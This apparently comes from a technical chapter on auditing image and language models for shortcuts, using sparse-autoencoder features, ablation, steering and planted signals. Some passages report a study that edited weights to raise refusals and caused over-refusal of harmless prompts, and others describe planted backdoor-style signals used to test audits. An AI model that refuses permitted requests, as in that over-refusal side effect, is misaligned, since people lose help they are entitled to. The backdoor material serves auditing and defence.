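To compare the descriptions, the researchers gave a language model three sets of generated text, one of them written while the feature was amplified, and asked which set matched the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. For SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the model chose the right set in 49.2% of cases using descriptions based on top examples, and in 56.5% using descriptions based on output weights. Top examples were better for predicting which inputs activate a feature, and combining the sources gave the best results on both tests. In a manual comparison of the two kinds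 of description for 100 features, 41% of the pairs were similar and 13% had no clear relation. An auditor should therefore record what activates a feature separately from what it promotes.

Output tokens can also help find inputs that activate features with no top examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that a public database listed as never active and built prompts from the tokens each one promoted or suppressed. These prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in the MLP layers.

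### How naming goes wrong

For large dictionaries, language models usually write the descriptions and often score them too. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three experts check such descriptions for an SAE with 16,384 features. Each expert judged about 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest. By this estimate, the descriptions fitted 45% to 51% of the features. Most of the others were active on examples with no coherent pattern, so a better description would not have helped. The percentages are rough, because the classifier's labels often disagreed with a slower review of 233 features. In that review set, 58% of the patternless features would have counted as well explained based on automatic scores alone. The order of reading also mattered. One expert read the descriptions before the examples and later reversed three judgements, while the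 two who read the examples first did not have this problem.

A feature's description also cannot cover concepts missing from the examples it is based on. *FADE* (2025) reports that the text dataset used to describe one set of features lacked some concepts, such as "new line", so the features for those concepts got poor descriptions.

Even a clear set of examples can mislead, because a feature can be active in one part of an image in response to something in another. A vision transformer, such as the one in CLIP, divides an image into patches and uses attention to move information between them. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found an SAE feature in CLIP that was most active on a patch of floor in the background. They treated the feature's activation as the output and used an attribution method to trace it back to the image. The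 patches that drove it showed spilled pills elsewhere in the image. The feature was active only when spilled pills appeared together with a frowning face, and the researchers named it "Despair". An auditor who relied on the activation heatmap might have wrongly reported that the model was using the floor as a shortcut.

Han and colleagues checked their method with a patch-insertion test. They added patches of the original image to a blank one in order of importance and measured how quickly the feature's activation returned. Across the layers tested, patches ranked by attribution restored it much faster than patches ranked by their own activation, though the gain was modest for features whose heatmaps already matched their meaning. A mostly blank image is unlike the photographs the network was trained on, so the test is better for comparing two rankings than for measuring how much a patch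 matters in an ordinary picture.

Han and colleagues also checked the first 100 features at each layer for mismatches between the two maps. Mismatches were rare before layer 9 and peaked at about 14% at layer 22. They made these judgements by hand and call them subjective, but mismatches seem common enough in late layers to justify tracing every shortlisted feature back to the input before naming it.

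*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that top examples give only correlational explanations of why a component is active. Tracing the activation back addresses that problem, but the auditor still has to intervene on the feature to establish that it affects the output.

### Ablation: does the output depend on the feature?

To ablate an SAE feature, Stevens and colleagues encode the activations and save the difference between the originals and the SAE's reconstruction. They change the feature's value, decode the result, add the difference back, and run the rest of the network. A classifier built on CLIP labelled one photograph "blue jay". When they reduced a feature they had identified as "blue feathers", the label changed to "Clark's nutcracker", a similar bird without blue plumage. Suppressing a "sand" feature everywhere in a picture changed the labels of the sand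 patches to earth or water and hardly affected the other patches. These are selected examples without control features, so they don't show how often such an intervention works.

Removing a feature completely leaves no strength to tune, as *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) points out. If the output doesn't change, the feature may still matter, because other features can carry the same information. The same study notes that a feature in one SAE may be split across several in a second SAE trained on the same layer from a different random starting point. The auditor should therefore also remove groups of features with similar meanings or directions.

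A count of changed labels can miss a large effect. In the invented heron classifier, ignoring the constants, the features together favour "heron" over "crane" by a margin of 2.8, and the reeds feature contributes 2.4 of that. Removing the reeds feature leaves a margin of 0.4, so the label is still "heron" even though six-sevenths of the margin has gone. Reporting the change in the margin as well as the label is therefore better.

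### Steering: is the feature enough?

If steering a feature makes the behaviour appear on inputs where it was absent, the feature's direction is enough to produce the behaviour at that strength. The feature may not have caused the behaviour in the original examples, particularly if the steering strength is far above the feature's normal activity.

The effect of amplifying a feature can also change with the strength used. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes a feature of the small language model Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct that was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because its top examples typically began with statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Amplifying this feature reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 87.5% to 34.4%, although the label implied that the share would hold steady or rise. Doubling the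 strength reduced it to zero. In many answers, the model adopted a contemplative voice in place of the disclaimer. However, 84 of the 96 answers at the lower strength were heavily repetitive, and a standard check for broken text had flagged none of them.

A feature with a similar label in Gemma 2 2B gave a clearer result. Steering against it reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers, as one would expect from the label. But it also raised the share of answers in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%, which one would not expect from the label, and the text remained about as varied as usual. A screen of 50 features in the Qwen model found no other clear case, partly because the text was often breaking down at the strengths where a change of voice might appear. An auditor should test several strengths in both directions and read the outputs at each one.

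### Editing the input: does the named thing matter?

Ablation and steering test the feature inside the network, but a finding such as "the classifier relies on reeds" is about something in the picture. To test it, the auditor edits only the reeds, then compares the effect on the output with that of a similar edit elsewhere in the picture.

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran both kinds of test on a classifier that sorted aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the last stage of the network, which represents each image as a 7-by-7 grid. Sharma then picked eight features that seemed to match parts such as landing gear, cabin windows and biplane struts. For each feature, Sharma blurred the 3-by-3 block of grid positions around each of the 50 test patches where it was most active.

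| Intervention | Average drop in the true class's logit | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the 3-by-3 block around the feature | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random 3-by-3 block | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Suppress the feature at all 49 positions | 0.098 | 0% |
| Suppress a random feature at all 49 positions | 0.000 | 0% |

Blurring the regions that the features pointed to had a clearly larger effect than blurring random regions. Suppressing a feature had only about a forty-sixth of the effect of blurring its region. Sharma suggests that the classifier's evidence is spread across several features and locations. The blur also removes everything else in the block, which may include much of the aircraft, so the result does not show that the classifier relies on the landing gear or the windows specifically. Blurring one grid position instead of nine changed only 1.5% of predictions, but it also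 lowered the feature's activation much less. An auditor should measure the feature's activation after every edit, because if the feature is still active, the edit has not removed what it responds to.

### Controls

The random feature in the aircraft study is a weak control. In a sparse dictionary, a feature picked at random is probably inactive on the image, and suppressing an inactive feature cannot change anything. Better controls are features about as active as the shortlisted feature on the same inputs. A shortlisted feature has a 1 in 100 chance of having a larger effect than 99 such controls by luck. An auditor who tests 100 shortlisted features this way should therefore expect about one to pass by luck, so those that pass need a second test on new examples.

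For steering, the equivalent control is a random direction that distorts the activations by the same amount. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the Qwen model still wrote an intact recipe for tomato soup when they pushed down any one of three features. When they pushed down all three at once, it sometimes wrote a recipe template filled with meaningless codes. The joint push was also larger, so they compared it with random directions that caused the same overall distortion. The codes appeared in 7 of 72 outputs with the three features and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions. They also tried five other sets of three active features, which damaged the text in different ways but produced the codes in none of 360 outputs. The effect therefore depended on the particular combination of features, and testing them one at a time at the same setting would have missed it.

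The SAE's reconstruction error can change the output even when the auditor has removed no features. Sharma therefore measured every drop relative to the output with the full reconstruction. Stevens and colleagues avoid most of the problem by adding the reconstruction error back.

The auditor also has to measure effects on other outputs, because an intervention that damages the whole network will lower the chosen output too. In a toy network, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) divides the drop in the target by the average change in everything else. If the ratio is near 1, the effect cannot be distinguished from general damage. For a language model, the auditor can check performance on unrelated tasks and the quality of the text. Pushing a feature in the wrong direction can also spoil a steering test. The study's first steering code always pushed features in the positive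 direction, although some had been matched to the opposite of the intended concept.

### Does attribution pick units that matter?

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways to rank the internal units of language models. The units were rows of the weight matrices, not SAE features, and each row produces one number inside the network. They set the lowest-ranked rows to zero, without retraining, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. If a ranking is good, this should raise perplexity only slightly. The table shows results for five of the rankings on Llama 3.1 8B. Stability is the correlation between the rankings computed from 8 and from 128 text samples.

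| Ranking | Stability | Perplexity after removing the lowest 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Weight size times activation (Wanda) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.913 | 830 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Relevance propagation and integrated gradients combined | 0.945 | 66 |

The attribution methods were far better at finding rows that could be removed without much harm to the model. The two most stable rankings were the worst at this, so getting the same list twice is not evidence that the list is right. As a control for relevance propagation, the researchers removed the same number of rows from each layer as the method had, but chose them at random. Perplexity was 459, lower than the 830 from the method's own ranking, so on this measure its advantage over average activation came from choosing the right layers rather than the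 right rows. For integrated gradients, the corresponding control gave 1,301, against 98 for the method's own ranking.

The second experiment is closer to a targeted audit. Eswar and colleagues scored rows by how much they favoured complying over refusing on harmful prompts, compared with matched harmless ones. They then removed the top rows to see whether the model would refuse more often. When they removed the 2% of rows ranked highest by relevance propagation in Llama 3.1 8B, the model refused 81% of prompts about hate and 93% of prompts about crime. Removing the same number of random rows from each layer gave 27% and 26%, so the choice of rows mattered here. Removing the rows ranked highest by average activation instead lowered refusals on hate prompts from 49% to 12%.

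The edits also had substantial side effects. The model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts, but its refusal rate on a harder set of harmless prompts that sound risky rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The hate and crime edits lowered accuracy on a mathematics test by 22 to 34 percentage points. The edits for medical and legal prompts required removing up to about 10% of the rows and reduced mathematics accuracy to zero.

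Relevance propagation and integrated gradients both increased refusals, yet their top 1% of rows overlapped by only 3% to 6%. Eswar and colleagues conclude that many different sets of rows are sufficient, but do not claim that any one set is necessary. A feature missing from an auditor's shortlist may therefore still matter, and two methods can produce different lists without either being wrong.

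Guo and colleagues selected up to ten SAE features per task on one set of prompts and ablated them on another. In every combination of model and task, ablating the features selected by attribution changed the output more than ablating those selected by correlation or by a linear probe. In three of four models, ablating the features selected by attribution also had a larger average effect than ablating those selected by a more elaborate statistical method.

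### When to report a feature as a cause

The auditor should decide in advance how large an effect would matter, for example a tenth of the logit margin, and run the tests on examples that played no part in the ranking. The results then support one of these verdicts about the feature:

| Verdict | Required result |
|---|---|
| Cause | Ablating the feature reduces the margin by at least the chosen amount and by more than ablating controls of similar activity, while unrelated outputs change much less. |
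| Correlate | The feature is reliably active when the output occurs. Ablating it, alone and with similar features, has an effect that is measured precisely enough to rule out the chosen amount. Steering it does not produce the output at any strength that leaves the model working normally. |
| Unresolved | Any other result, including tests that disagree, missing controls and too few examples. |

If steering a feature produces the output but ablating it does not reduce the output, the verdict is unresolved, because the feature can produce the output but there is no evidence that it did so in the examples. If a group of features passes the ablation test but no single member does, the auditor should report the group as the cause. A feature that is always active when the output occurs may still only correlate with it. For example, the feature may detect a backdoor trigger without controlling the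 response.

The feature's name needs separate evidence. To report that reeds cause the "heron" label, the auditor must also show that removing reeds from photographs lowers both the feature's activation and the heron margin more than a similar edit elsewhere does. If only the ablation test succeeds, the report can call the feature a cause but should present its interpretation as tentative.

By this rule, the aircraft study supports the claim that the blurred regions affect the classification. It does not show whether each of the eight features affects it individually, because their effects were small, the control features were probably inactive, and Sharma did not ablate the eight features in groups.

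## Finding shortcuts in ImageNet classifiers class by class

The band-aid finding comes from a much larger audit by Singla and Feizi, which covered 232 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They took the top five features for each class from a robust version of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and had people judge the resulting 1,160 pairs of class and feature.

Five crowd workers looked at each pair of class and feature. One panel described the class with a definition and three photographs. The other showed the five images on which the feature was most active, a heatmap for each, and copies altered to exaggerate whatever the feature responds to. The altered copies help when a heatmap covers two things. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the feature responded to the wires. The workers then decided whether the highlighted thing was part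 of the main object, a separate object or the background. Singla and Feizi labelled the feature core for that class if most workers chose the main object, and spurious otherwise.

The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five features were spurious. Each of the five ranks produced at least 19 spurious features, with more at ranks four and five than at ranks one to three. These counts don't suggest that shortcuts stop at rank five, and Singla and Feizi say that a thorough audit may need to include lower-ranked features.

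### The extension to all 1,000 classes

The first 232 classes included those on which several existing models did best and worst, so they were not a random sample. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) applied the same procedure to the remaining 768. Of the 5,000 pairs in the two studies, 630 are spurious, and these fall in 357 classes. The share of spurious pairs was 12.2% in the new classes and 13.8% in the first 232, so the choice of classes seems to have made little difference.

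A name based on five images may not fit the other images that activate the feature. To check this, the researchers took, for each feature, the 260 training images of the class that activated it most, about a fifth of the class's images. They showed workers 15 of these with heatmaps and asked whether the heatmaps highlighted the same attribute throughout. For 95.26% of the 5,000 pairs, most workers said yes. The figure was 96.48% for core features but 86.83% for spurious ones, so about one in eight of the reported spurious features failed the check. The lower figure is the relevant one for an auditor who wants a list of shortcuts. The check tests only consistency, not whether the workers were right to call a feature spurious or whether the network depends on it.

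Having five workers judge each pair takes 25,000 judgements for the whole of ImageNet. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) instead uses an AI model to judge the features of a classifier meant to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. The AI model is told to give a score from 0, for clear evidence of the condition, to 10, for clearly spurious features such as tubes, wires and image borders. This makes it practical to assess many more features, though a person with medical training would still need to check a sample of the scores.

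### What a drop in accuracy under noise measures

The noise that Singla and Feizi added to the band-aid photographs, and to those of other classes, follows a simple formula:

noisy image = x + σ(z × m)

where x is the image, z is random noise, m is the heatmap with values from 0 to 1, and σ sets the strength. At the mild setting they used, σ = 0.25, a classifier that ignores the region should give the same answer as before. The researchers decided against blacking out the region. Classifiers have not trained on pictures with black patches, so a drop in accuracy could come from the strangeness of the picture.

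An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly labelled 95.4% of the images of a drake, a male duck. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region did. One such pair of regions was enough to include a class in the 34, so the classifier may not have relied mainly on spurious features in all of them.

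Strictly, the drop measures how sensitive the classifier is to mild noise in a region. A larger region receives more noise in total, but Singla and Feizi saw similar trends when they equalised the amount. Singla and colleagues later identified three faults in how the first study compared core and spurious regions across classes. The two sets of accuracies came from different images, because only 357 classes have a spurious feature while 985 have a core one. The heatmaps for spurious features were less reliable. The regions could overlap, so noise meant for the background could also fall on the object.

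In the revised test, the researchers enlarge the core region until it covers more of the object, and treat everything outside it as spurious. Core accuracy is the accuracy with noise outside the core region, and spurious accuracy is the accuracy with noise on it. They combine the two into a score called relative core sensitivity:

RCS = (core accuracy − spurious accuracy) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

where ā is the average of the two accuracies and the denominator is the largest gap possible at that average. Without the division, a classifier that tolerates noise well would show a small gap whatever it relied on. One ResNet-50 had a core accuracy of 52.0% and a spurious accuracy of 12.1%. Its gap was 39.9 points out of a possible 64.1, so its RCS was about 0.62.

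Across 42 models, RCS averaged 0.41 for convolutional networks, which scan the image with small filters, and 0.23 for transformers. Two models with almost the same ordinary accuracy differed by 9 points in core accuracy, a difference the usual benchmark score would not have shown. Adversarial training, which makes a network robust, lowered the average RCS for ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. The robust networks in these audits may therefore rely on spurious features somewhat more than the ordinary networks they stand in for. The revised test also gives one score for a whole model, so it no longer shows whether the classifier relies on a particular feature, such as the water around a drake.

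### Sorting photographs by their spurious features

*Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) measures how much classifiers rely on spurious features, using unaltered photographs. Each image in the 357 classes gets a score, which is the average activation of the features that workers judged spurious for its class, after the activations are put on a common scale. In the otter class, sorting by this score puts otters in water at the top and otters on land at the bottom. The spurious gap is a classifier's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked test images of each class minus its accuracy on the ten lowest.

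All 89 models tested did worse on the low-ranked images, by 10 to 30 points. Some of that gap may have other causes, since an otter on land could be harder to recognise for reasons besides the missing water. The gaps for individual classes were similar across models, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.69. This is good evidence that an audit of one robust network is informative about others trained on similar data, though each finding still needs a test on the network in question.

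The noise test and the sorted photographs give conflicting results for CLIP. In the noise test, the transformer versions of CLIP, used without further training, had the lowest RCS of any group. On the sorted photographs, CLIP did better on low-ranked images than its accuracy on high-ranked ones would predict. The sorted photographs deserve more weight for predicting how a model will behave on ordinary pictures.

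In 15.7% of the classes, the models were less accurate on high-ranked images than on low-ranked ones. For "car wheel", accuracy was 54.2% lower. The spurious feature for that class was the metal body of the car, which is core for several other classes, so the models were likely to mislabel a wheel shown with most of its car. In the study, 63.8% of the spurious features were core for some other class, so a list of suspicious features is of little use unless it gives the class for each one.

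Moayeri and colleagues also used the ranking for a quick repair, retraining only the last layer of five models on the 100 lowest-ranked training images from each class. This reduced the gap by 10 to 20 points but lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random images per class did not close the gap, so the improvement came from the choice of images.

An auditor can apply the same method to a new task without training another robust network, by fitting a new last layer on the existing features. When Moayeri and colleagues did this for hair colour in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, some of the top features responded to faces instead of hair, and the images at the top and bottom of the ranking differed in skin colour. Researchers had already used CelebA to study a shortcut based on gender, but Moayeri and colleagues believe they were the first to report the racial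 one, which they found without specifying it in advance. Their evidence was the images and heatmaps, and they did not measure how often a classifier mislabels blond people with brown skin.

### When a spurious feature is harmful

Hummingbirds often appear beside bird feeders, so a classifier may use a feeder as extra evidence for a hummingbird that is also in the picture, much as people use context. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus and colleagues therefore call a spurious feature harmful only if it can trigger the class without any object of that class in the picture. Feeders meet this definition because classifiers label photographs of them "hummingbird" even when there is no hummingbird. Some of these photographs show bees, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

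The noise tests and the spurious gap cannot establish harm in this sense, because they only use photographs from the class itself. These measures show that a classifier does worse when the feature is noisy or missing, which is closer to ablation than to steering. Ordinary test accuracy can also miss the problem. If a test set has no photographs of empty feeders, labeling every feeder a hummingbird does not lower a classifier's accuracy.

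Neuhaus and colleagues searched for harmful features using neural PCA, their class-wise principal component analysis. They multiplied each activation by its output weight before computing the components, which tend to separate groups of images within the class. For example, one component captures the group of hummingbird training images that show a feeder, about 15% of the total. Ranking neurons by their average contribution would instead favour features that most of the images share.

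For each class, the researchers took the 128 components with the most variance and generated an image for each one, starting from plain grey and adjusting the pixels to raise the component's contribution to the logit. They then kept the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class. Starting from grey matters because the resulting image may contain only a feeder, while an exaggerated copy of a hummingbird photograph would still contain the hummingbird.

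A machine-learning researcher then looked at each class's ten components and marked a component as spurious if it met three conditions. The generated image had to show mainly something outside the class, the top five training images had to consistently show the same thing, and the heatmaps had to fall mostly off the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. A second person checked the 337 marked components, which left 322 spurious features in 230 classes.

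### Testing the feature without the object

A generated image only suggests that a classifier relies on a shortcut, so Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs. Their dataset, Spurious ImageNet, covers 100 of the features, each from a different class, with 75 photographs per feature drawn from a public collection of 9 million. Two people had to agree that each photograph showed the feature but not the class object, and at least two of four classifiers had to give it the class label anyway.

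The researchers mix these photographs with real test images of the class and rank them all by the probability the classifier assigns to the class. The classifier's score is the ROC-AUC of that ranking. A classifier that does not rely on the feature should score close to 1.0, because none of the Spurious ImageNet photographs contains the object.

The robust network used in the search had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.630. A vision transformer trained only on the usual 1,000 classes scored 0.850, and the same design scored 0.917 when first trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger set with separate classes for bird feeders and flags. More data therefore reduced the problem but did not remove it. A high score can also be misleading. One strong classifier scored 0.93 for "quill" but still labelled more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting as quills, because ROC-AUC measures only whether real quills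 get higher probabilities than those photographs.

Each photograph in Spurious ImageNet had to mislead at least two classifiers to be included, so the dataset shows that these features can trigger a class, but not how often they do. In a small check, Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten photographs each of bird feeders, buildings by canals, and US flags without using a model to choose them. The robust network labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the canal scenes "gondola", and seven of the flags "flagpole".

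They also tried a repair called SpuFix, which removes the positive contributions of the marked components from the logit and needs no retraining. With SpuFix, the three counts fell to three, four and zero. The network's mean ROC-AUC on Spurious ImageNet rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while its accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 57.4% to 56.8%.

### Missed features and differences between networks

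For 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, the earlier audit had reported no spurious feature. Some of these may be shortcuts that the auditors missed, and others may be shortcuts that their network did not have. The two audits also differed in how they read the features:

| | Singla and colleagues | Neuhaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-50, robust to one type of alteration | ResNet-50, robust to several types |
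| Read for each class | 5 neurons | 10 components |
| Judges | Majority of five crowd workers | Two people who had to agree |
| Aim | Any spurious feature | Harmful spurious features |
| Result | 630 features in 357 classes | 322 features in 230 classes |

Neuhaus and colleagues tested the earlier study's network on their photographs for three classes. It also relied on feeders and red flowers for "hummingbird", graffiti for "freight car" and plants for "koala", so the earlier auditors had missed shortcuts in the network they examined.

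The evidence for the other 43 classes is less direct. Over all 100 classes, the earlier network had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.651, almost as low as the later network's 0.630. Even if it had scored a perfect 1.0 in all 46 classes, its average in the remaining 54 would have been about 0.35, well below chance. A difference between the networks therefore probably explains only part of the gap, but the classes where it does so cannot be identified from the average.

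Neuhaus and colleagues also ran their component analysis on the earlier network, examining five components to match the five neurons. For "hummingbird", the feeder appeared among the components but not among the neurons. One reason is that the top neurons often duplicated one another. For "badger", three of the five had the same top images, so the workers effectively judged three features instead of five. For "groom", four neurons had very similar images, but the workers labelled three of them spurious and one core by majority vote. An auditor can catch both problems by comparing the top images of the shortlisted features before anyone judges them, and by examining features further down the list when several are the same.

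At least 127 classes had findings in the first audit but none in the second, since the first reported spurious features in 357 classes and the second in 230. The second audit's stricter definition must account for some of these. But nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in either network, so neither audit's miss rate has been measured, and a class without findings could easily contain a shortcut. Measuring the miss rate requires a network whose shortcuts are known in advance, usually because researchers planted them.

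### Vision transformers

Both ImageNet audits examine the last layer of a convolutional network. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes how to trace a class back through all the layers of a vision transformer. The researchers train an SAE on the residual stream at every layer. For one image, they select the few features in the last layer with the greatest effect on the class logit. They then select the features in the layer before with the greatest estimated effect on those, and so on back to the first layer. They average each feature over the whole image, which keeps the graph small enough to read but discards where the feature was active.

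In the graph for a photograph of a freight car, with three features per layer, the last-layer "freight car" feature drew on features for graffiti, containers and wheels. The researchers made such graphs for seven ImageNet classes, using one photograph for each, and found the expected spurious feature every time. They then ablated that one feature per class and compared the result with SpuFix, which uses all the training images of a class:

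| Vision transformer | ImageNet accuracy | Mean ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| One spurious feature ablated per class | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 0.848 | 0.917 |

The improvement indicates that the ablated features helped trigger the classes, and that a feature found in one photograph can matter in others. A control in which the researchers ablated other active features from the same graphs would strengthen this evidence. The study provides much weaker evidence that the method can discover shortcuts, because earlier work had already reported the shortcuts in all seven classes, and the researchers chose photographs that contained them and picked out the spurious feature by hand. They also did not count shortcuts that the graphs missed, so the seven successes do not give a detection rate.

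Chen and colleagues tried to automate the search with their cross-layer transcoders, whose fixed weights connect early features to later ones. For a given class, they first find the late feature with the most influence on the logit. For every earlier feature, they then compare the strength of its connection to that late feature with how often the two are active together in images of the class. The images come from ImageNet and two other collections, to reduce the bias of any single one. They classify a strongly connected earlier feature as causal if it is often active together with the late feature, and as spurious if it rarely is.

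This rule works for graffiti, which appears on only some freight cars, but it would probably fail for a shortcut that appears in nearly every image of the class. In many of ImageNet's hockey puck photographs, for example, the puck is tiny or not visible and the players fill the picture. Classifiers have learned to label hockey players "puck" even when there is no puck. A feature for hockey players would be active in most puck images, so the rule would classify it as causal.

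Chen and colleagues demonstrate the rule on two classes, "freight car" and "hummingbird", where it flagged graffiti and the bird feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported both shortcuts. These cases show that the rule can work, but not how many shortcuts it would miss or how many harmless features it would flag across the other classes.

Their ablation test covers 50 classes. Removing the ten top-ranked features cut CLIP's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.22, whereas its accuracy was 0.66 when random features were removed instead. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.44 after removing the top-ranked features and to 0.66 after removing random ones. The ranking therefore finds features that the models depend on for correct answers, but it does not separate the core features from the spurious ones.

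Chen and colleagues also tested whether they could remove a shortcut, using Waterbirds, a dataset in which most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. A classifier built on CLIP had learned to use the background and correctly classified only 48% of waterbirds on land. The researchers made one graph from images with water backgrounds and another from images with land backgrounds. They assumed that features in both graphs related to the birds and features in only one related to the background, then set the presumed background features to their average values. For comparison, they applied the same procedure to SAE features and tested SpLiCE, an earlier method in which a person removes concepts such as "forest" from the last layer.

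| Intervention | Accuracy on landbirds on land | Accuracy on waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Transcoder features | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| SAE features, better of two SAEs | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Random features among the highly active ones | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The random features were also highly active, which makes them a fair control. Ablating them made the classifier worse on waterbirds, so the choice of features mattered. But the procedure starts from images already sorted by background, so it can only remove a shortcut that the auditor knows about. The results also leave out landbirds on water, the other unusual combination, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from recognizing birds better and how much from answering "waterbird" more often.

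## Testing the audit on shortcuts planted in advance

Researchers measure what an audit misses by planting a shortcut, since nobody has a full list of a network's natural ones. They add a signal to the training images of one class, train a network, and confirm that it uses the signal. They then know that an audit of that network should find the signal. Contests on planted backdoors use the same idea.

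### Heatmaps that mark the shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird on a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network correctly classified 97% of pictures that showed only a background, so it had learned the shortcut.

The researchers made heatmaps with 15 pixel attribution methods and compared them with two ideal maps, using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. The first ideal map put all the importance on the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against this map, and two scored below 0.1. The second ideal map also took account of what each method highlighted when the background appeared alone. All 15 methods scored at least 0.78 against the second map, and one of the two that had scored below 0.1 against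 the first had the highest score, 0.98. Most of the methods marked the planted background, but their scores depend heavily on the choice of ideal map.

In a separate study, 54 people played the part of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They looked at photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and the heatmaps, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the classifier for sale. The median ratings, one for each heatmap method, were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal classifier and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the faulty classifier's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it.

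Participants rejected classifiers with other faults more firmly, mainly because those classifiers predicted the wrong breeds. A classifier that relies on a shortcut usually labels ordinary test images correctly, so its predictions on them don't reveal the fault.

### Known and unknown shortcuts

Every test picture in the bird and dog experiment contained a planted background, so the heatmaps had a shortcut to mark. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied audits in which the auditor does not know what to look for. A shortcut is known if the auditor already suspects the signal and can choose inputs that contain it, and unknown if the auditor receives only the model. For example, an engineer might have to approve an arthritis detector without knowing that it relies on the hospital's tag on the X-ray.

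The study covered three tasks: judging the stage of bone development from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising ten dog breeds. The planted signal was a text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background, and it was always paired with a single class. In the hand task, for example, the researchers put the tag "MGH" on X-rays from the pre-puberty class.

To check that a network had learned the signal, the researchers took images that it did not assign to the chosen class, added the signal, and measured the share that it then assigned to that class. They call this share the spurious score. If the tag moves 90 of 100 X-rays into the pre-puberty class, the score is 0.90. They counted a network as relying on the signal if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. The score is essentially a backdoor's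 attack success rate. A score of 0.85 shows a very strong dependence, and many natural shortcuts are probably weaker and harder to find.

The spurious score requires a signal that the researcher can insert. For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) describes a screen that uses existing examples instead. The screen selects texts that contain a suspicious cue but whose correct label differs from the one that usually accompanies the cue. It then tests whether the classifier predicts that usual label more often for these texts than when the cue is absent.

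Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of normal and shortcut networks in several ways. The table gives the similarity scores for the tag in the hand task, where the ideal map marks only the tag. They treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
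| Shortcut network and ideal map, tag present | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network and ideal map, tag present | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Normal and shortcut networks, tag present | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Normal and shortcut networks, tag absent | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The heatmaps marked a known tag, as the first row shows, but they also gave false alarms, partly marking the tag when the network did not rely on it. In the dog task, the gradient maps of the normal network matched the ideal map slightly better than those of the shortcut network (0.76 versus 0.71). None of the four methods reliably revealed the blur.

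Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last row and similar results that the heatmaps do not reveal an unknown signal. The scores alone don't fully support this conclusion, because three of the four methods gave considerably different maps for the two networks. However, an auditor usually has no normal network for comparison, and a heatmap cannot highlight a tag on an X-ray that has none.

The study also tested TCAV, which uses internal activations. The researchers chose as concepts six bones and joints that a radiologist would examine, plus the planted signals. When they tested for the tag or the stripes, the concept scores differed significantly between shortcut and normal networks, but when they tested for the blur, the scores did not. An auditor who did not suspect a shortcut would have only the six anatomical concepts, and the scores for those did not differ significantly for any signal.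 This does not prove that the scores were the same, but TCAV can only test concepts that someone supplies. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps.

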